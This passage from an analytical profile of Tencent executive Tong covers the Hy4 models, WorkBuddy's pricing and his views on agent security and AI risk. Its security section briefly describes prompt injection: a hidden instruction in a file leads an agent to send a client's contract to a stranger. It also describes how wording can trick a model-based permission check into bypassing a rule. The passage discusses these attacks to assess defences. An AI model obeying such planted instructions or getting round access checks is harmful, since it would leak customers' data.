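Its language models have improved faster. On 28 August Tencent released a preview of Hy4 with 770 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Hy3 had fewer than 300 billion. In a blind test, 163 of Tencent's own experts compared Hy4's work on 203 engineering tasks with that of two leading Chinese models. The preview scored 2.99 out of 4, against 2.92 for GLM-5.3 and 2.94 for Kimi K3, according to *腾讯发布混元 Hy4 preview 模型* (杨, 2026). The reported percentages work out at 95 wins and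 82 losses against GLM-5.3, and 104 wins and 83 losses against Kimi K3, with the rest tied. Differences that small could easily be luck, so the test suggests that Tencent had caught up with these rivals on such work, but doesn't show that it had passed them.

Tong announced on 29 October that the finished version of Hy4 would be released soon, according to IT之家's *腾讯混元Hy4、Hy4 flash AI模型即将发布* (2026), and Tencent released it on 4 November. It was the first Hy model that could interpret images, and it could also operate a computer. In a search test that Tencent designed, the rate of hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) fell from 15.76% in the preview to 5.45% in the finished version, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯Hy4正式版来了* (2026).

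Tencent called Hy4 one of the strongest open models, which others can download and run, but admitted it was still far behind the best closed ones. So by Tencent's own account, the criticism that it was slow holds for its models, but it is much weaker for office agents, where WorkBuddy was early.

### Tokens and the choice of models

Language models process text in short pieces called tokens, often a word or part of one. Every token takes computing power, so providers usually charge by the token. Hy4 costs 6 yuan per million tokens that it reads and 18 yuan per million that it writes, according to Caijing's *腾讯混元发布新一代大语言模型 Hy4* (2026). Rereading text that the system has recently processed and stored costs 0.3 yuan per million tokens.

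If an agent reads 200,000 tokens of company documents and writes a 10,000-token report, the job costs 1.38 yuan at these prices, or 0.24 yuan if the documents are already stored. That is cheap for one report, but an agent may go through its material many times in a single job, and a large company may run thousands of jobs a day. Agents' heavy token use also makes it hard to compare usage of different products. Caixin reported in October that WorkBuddy now consumes more tokens than Yuanbao, but it could do so with far fewer users because agents' tasks are longer.

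Tong's products offer models from several companies, including Kimi's maker, and businesses can also connect models they run themselves. WorkBuddy's automatic mode chooses a model for each task. Tong says he offers this choice because customers don't want to be tied to one supplier, model rankings may change every two weeks, and a model that is good value for one task can be expensive for another. Developers can use a cheap model for simple work and save the expensive one for hard problems.

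The policy also protects Tong from the weaknesses of Tencent's own models. WorkBuddy can succeed even when Hunyuan is not the best model available, and Tencent Cloud earns money by selling access to other companies' models. But the policy also makes it easier for customers to leave. When a reporter asked in October whether departing customers could take their skills with them, Tong said yes, because skills are just text. He wanted customers to stay, but thought an open product would attract more of them.

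### How agents are to pay for themselves

Tong doesn't think advertising can pay for agents. Advertising can support an ordinary mobile app because each additional user costs very little to serve. An agent's costs are high and depend on what each user asks for, and he doubted that advertisers would cover such unpredictable costs. That leaves charging users, for example by subscription, or their employers.

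He expects WorkBuddy to follow the path of Tencent Meeting, which attracted individuals as well as companies. In June he said its team had no commercial target because Tencent was still investing in it. By October it was earning some money from businesses, mainly for security and management features, but he still hadn't set the team a target. He said that the outside companies supplying services through WorkBuddy couldn't work for nothing, that running it at that scale was expensive, and that Tencent's capital was "also limited".

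Customers could pay for results instead of tokens. Tong thought this would work in some industries but would often cause disputes, because an agent is seldom the only reason a sale or project succeeds. He expected both pricing methods to remain in use.

He proposed two tests of whether AI at work is worth its cost. The first is whether people would be willing to give it up, and he told reporters that they themselves would find it hard to go back to working without it. The second is whether a company's savings and extra revenue exceed what it pays for tokens. He argued that cheaper Chinese models make the second test easier to pass, and he said some firms were already getting more sales from the same marketing budget.

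On this basis, he said that office AI was already commercially viable. But the first test measures habit, and people can come to depend on a tool that loses money for its maker. He named no customers and gave no amounts for the second test. He acknowledged that a company that buys AI without reorganising its work may get no return on its spending.

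## What has he said about the safety and control of AI?

Tong talks about AI safety mainly as company security, meaning who may use an agent, what data it can reach and how to stop it from doing damage. His fullest statement is in the August 2026 essay where he also defended Tencent's pace in AI. He has said much less about what AI might do to society.

### Personal agents and service agents

In the August essay, Tong divided agents into two kinds according to whose wishes they carry out. A personal agent works for the person using it. It interprets what that person wants and then writes an email, looks up information or produces a report. His example is WorkBuddy.

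Tong wrote that a service agent, which works for the organisation that provides it, must take responsibility for all the data it puts out and prevent users from abusing it. Such an agent might answer customers' questions, give sales staff product information, or handle employees' legal and personnel queries. Its developers decide which model it uses, what data it can reach, which procedures it follows and what permissions it grants.

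Software can't be legally responsible, so some company has to be. Tong presumably meant the organisation that runs the service, since it makes all those choices. He didn't discuss how it would share the blame with Tencent or the model's maker.

He gave the example of an employee writing a report on a customer. WorkBuddy works out the goal, splits the job into steps, organises the material and writes a first draft. When it needs customer data, pricing rules or a contract template, it sends a request to the service agent in charge of them. The service agent verifies who is asking, checks whether that person may have the data, and defends against attacks. It then gathers the information and returns an accurate answer.

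In October, Tong gave reporters a reason not to let WorkBuddy read a company's database directly. He said a database doesn't contain that much of the company's business logic or its access rules, according to Jiemian's second interview. For example, a company might let salespeople see discounts only for clients in their own region. A database can enforce some limits of this kind, but companies often build them into their sales software. An agent that reads the database directly, using a password with broad access, bypasses the limits in the software, whereas a service agent can apply them to every request.

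### What the design protects against

The design works best against an employee, or an employee's agent, who asks for too much. If WorkBuddy misunderstands its task and requests every customer's records, the service agent can refuse. An outsider who can't prove their identity should get nothing. The design should also reduce invented facts, because prices and contract terms come from the company's records rather than a model's training.

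It does much less once the service agent has approved a request. WorkBuddy then holds the data and could email it to the wrong person. An attacker could also use prompt injection, hiding instructions for an AI in a document or web page. If WorkBuddy read a file that told it to fetch a client's contract and send it to a stranger, the service agent would receive a valid request from an employee entitled to see the contract. To prevent this, a company also has to control what the personal agent does with data after receiving it.

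The service agent can be a weak point too. If a language model decides who gets access, a cleverly worded request might get the model to bypass a rule. It is safer to have ordinary program code check identity and permissions, so that the model can't bypass them. Tong didn't specify how the checks would work. He said most traditional companies would find it laborious to build a good service agent from free components, and recommended Tencent Cloud's agent development platform, ADP, which includes security controls. He may well be right about the work involved, but he was also promoting his company's product.

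The service agent protects the provider from users who abuse it, but Tong described no matching protection for users. For example, an insurer could run a service agent that discourages valid claims, and the agent would be doing what its provider wanted.

### A secure environment for agents

Tong returned to the subject on 29 October 2026 at Tencent's Global Digital Ecosystem Summit, which 东方财富网's *腾讯汤道生：AI智能体重塑企业生产力 日均Token调用量已超500万亿* (2026) places in Shenzhen. He told reporters that companies were no longer hesitating over whether to invest in AI. He more often heard that they very much wanted to use it, and that the key question was how to build a secure environment. His remarks are useful evidence of what Tencent's customers ask about, though companies that talk to the head of its cloud business are probably keener on AI than most.

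His keynote that day included Tencent's answer, a set of "trustworthy AI" controls. 财经网's *腾讯汤道生：WorkBuddy 将开放架构，支持企业自建 Agent 网络* (2026) describes four of them:

- The company manages each agent's identity in the same permission system as its other users.
- The system records everything an agent does.
- It encrypts private data throughout.
- It blocks high-risk operations outright.

These measures are sensible but have known limits. A record helps investigators after an accident but doesn't prevent one. Encryption protects data from thieves but does little to stop an agent from misusing data it is allowed to read, because a model normally needs readable text. Blocking requires someone to decide in advance which operations are dangerous, and an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look routine.

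Tong announced in the same speech that WorkBuddy would accept agents and messaging systems from other companies. He said the choice of model, agent and messaging system was entirely up to the customer. This also leaves customers with more of the risk, because they have to trust each outside agent they use. Tencent said the platform had more than 50,000 partners and developers, but 财经网 gives no details of how Tencent vets their work.

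The article ends with an unattributed line about safety not giving way to efficiency. It attributes to Tong the statement that in the AI era "speed itself is competitiveness".

### Private messages

Agents become more useful as they read more of a person's messages, but privacy becomes harder to protect. Tong treats work messages differently from private ones. WorkBuddy can use the conversations, documents and meeting records it is authorised to read in WeCom, Tencent's messaging service for companies. He told reporters that Tencent had designed the connection with users' privacy in mind, and that WeCom's agent could exchange information with WorkBuddy's if it had full authorisation. He didn't say whether the employee or the employer gives that permission, which matters because an employer may be willing to share conversations that its staff would rather keep private.

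Besides cost, Tong's case for a separate system in WeChat was that personal chats contained "extremely sensitive" information. That is the better reason for keeping WeChat's AI apart from WorkBuddy, but he did not describe what the separate design does to protect the chats. A separate assistant that reads private chats would still pose a privacy problem.

Reporters also asked him about Muse, a personal agent that goes through a user's emails, text messages and notifications and offers help without being asked. Tong said whether a consumer product in China could match Muse would depend largely on how much of this context it could get. In that answer he treated access to personal information as something the product needs, and didn't mention the privacy risk he had raised about WeChat.

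### Many models or one general system

Tong made his best-known remarks about the direction of AI on 21 January 2026, in a session called "China's AI+ Economy" at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He spoke alongside Yutong Zhang, president of the AI company Moonshot, the investor Hisham Alrayes and Gong Ke, a professor at Nankai University. Gong explained that China's "AI+" plan of August 2025 doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Instead, the plan aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

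Tong said people tend to think of AI as "one big supersystem" and call it AGI, when there are many types of models for different purposes. He talked about retailers using image models to design products faster and drug companies using AI to look for new medicines. He said Tencent's cloud tools support many models because customers want choices. He also wanted to bring costs down so that AI could spread widely, "leaving nobody behind". Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* has the full transcript, with many errors.

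He had made an earlier form of this argument at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2023. According to 文汇报 (2023), he said that general models could solve 70% to 80% of the problems in a hundred situations but might not fully meet a company's needs in any particular one. He was concerned that a company would pay for a model that did its job badly. *How Advanced AI and Large Industry Models Can Benefit Businesses* (Tong, 2023), the published version of his keynote, recommends powerful models designed for particular industries.

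Tong's reasons in both versions were cost, choice and fit. He could have argued for narrow models on safety grounds, since they do fewer things and should be easier to test, but he didn't in either version. His own products don't depend on narrow models. He said in October that WorkBuddy uses models with more than a trillion parameters.

When he and Tong spoke on stage in Beijing on 5 June 2026, Yao Shunyu gave a reason to doubt that specialisation will win. He said that even a programming agent needs to be good at conversation, search, following instructions and reasoning, according to Banyuetan's Chinese transcript. He also said he wanted to build a long-term organisation in China based on AGI. Tong replied by praising Tencent's practical way of working and did not address the point about AGI. Sinica's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey* (2026) translates the conversation.

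Tencent's *Unlocking AI for All and Bringing Value Within Reach* (2026) presents a more polished version of the Davos remarks. It quotes Tong as saying that AI "simply won't scale" if it costs too much, a line missing from Geopolitechs' transcript. The article also talks of scaling AI "responsibly", but that is Tencent's wording, not a quotation from Tong. It describes customers' freedom to choose a model as shifting control back to the people using the technology. This is control over a supplier, not over what an AI system does.

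### Jobs and education

Near the end of the Davos session, an economist from Amman asked the panel about AI's harm to education and the labour market. Gong said it was a big challenge to get students to think deeply and not settle for instant answers, and that AI would replace some jobs, so China planned to retrain workers. Tong said only that "we need to learn how to ask the right questions", which didn't address either harm, though there was little time left. Earlier he had encouraged young people to be curious and to use free tools such as Yuanbao in their learning.

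At a dinner that Tencent hosted in Davos the same day, Tong said that "nobody can agree with anything on artificial intelligence". He added that people are different because they can hold different opinions and still work together (Zhang, 2026, *Tech Leaders, Experts Highlight Importance of Adaptability Amid Fragmentation*).

He wrote more about work in his August essay, although he didn't treat job losses as a risk. He wrote that large teams working in sequence had become bloated and inefficient now that AI lets fewer people do the same work. He also called technology only a means and people the end, as Phoenix Finance reported. He didn't discuss what should happen to the people a smaller team no longer needs. A remark at the June event about everyone losing their jobs within two years came from Yao (李, 2026), who was describing a Silicon Valley view that he rejected.

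### Alignment and catastrophic risk

Tong's account of agents largely takes for granted that they are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals people intend. He assumes that a personal agent will follow its user and a service agent will follow its provider, and asks what each should be allowed to do. Permissions would limit the damage from an agent that pursued some other goal, but they wouldn't reveal that it was doing so.

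The table shows what kind of risk he addressed in his main statements.

| Date | Place or publication | Audience | Risk he addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Shanghai | Conference audience | General models that don't fully meet a company's needs |
| November 2023 | German-Chinese economic summit, Shanghai | Business leaders | None from AI |
| January 2026 | World Economic Forum, Davos | Forum participants | High costs and reliance on one model |
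| August 2026 | Tencent's in-house magazine | Tencent staff | Unauthorised access to data, misuse and attacks |
| October 2026 | Tencent's summit, Shenzhen | Conference audience and reporters | Insecure agents and exposure of private data |

At Davos, in the published text of his November 2023 speech, and in his account of the two kinds of agent, Tong didn't mention alignment, loss of human control or a catastrophe caused by AI. He also didn't comment at Davos on how governments should regulate AI, even though the session was about government policy. According to *Tencent Focuses on LLMs, Agents, Infrastructure, and Knowledge Bases* (Zhang, 2025), the four priorities he set out for Tencent's AI strategy in May 2025 were models, agents, knowledge bases and infrastructure.

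This is weak evidence about what he privately believes. Tong sells cloud services, and most of these audiences had come to hear about business. He also speaks in public often and may have discussed the larger risks elsewhere. But he is responsible for an agent that acts on people's behalf in thousands of workplaces, so it would be useful to know whether he thinks such systems can be trusted to do what people intend.

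The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, argues in its January 2026 report on AI safety governance that AI safety differs from traditional network and data security because the risks are more varied, testing is harder and defences are still experimental. Most of the controls in Tong's keynote come from traditional security.

### Tencent's commitments

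Tencent's public promises are broader than Tong's statements. The contents of its 2025 social value report present "AI for good" as an extension of its older motto, "Technology for Good", and include a section on keeping the digital world safe. Tong called "Technology for Good" Tencent's "key value" in *A Digital Bridge for International Cooperation* (Tong, 2023), but his examples of social responsibility were carbon neutrality and green electricity. China's AI Industry Alliance also drew up safety commitments for AI companies in December 2024. Tong mentioned neither the alliance nor its commitments at Davos or in his account of agents.
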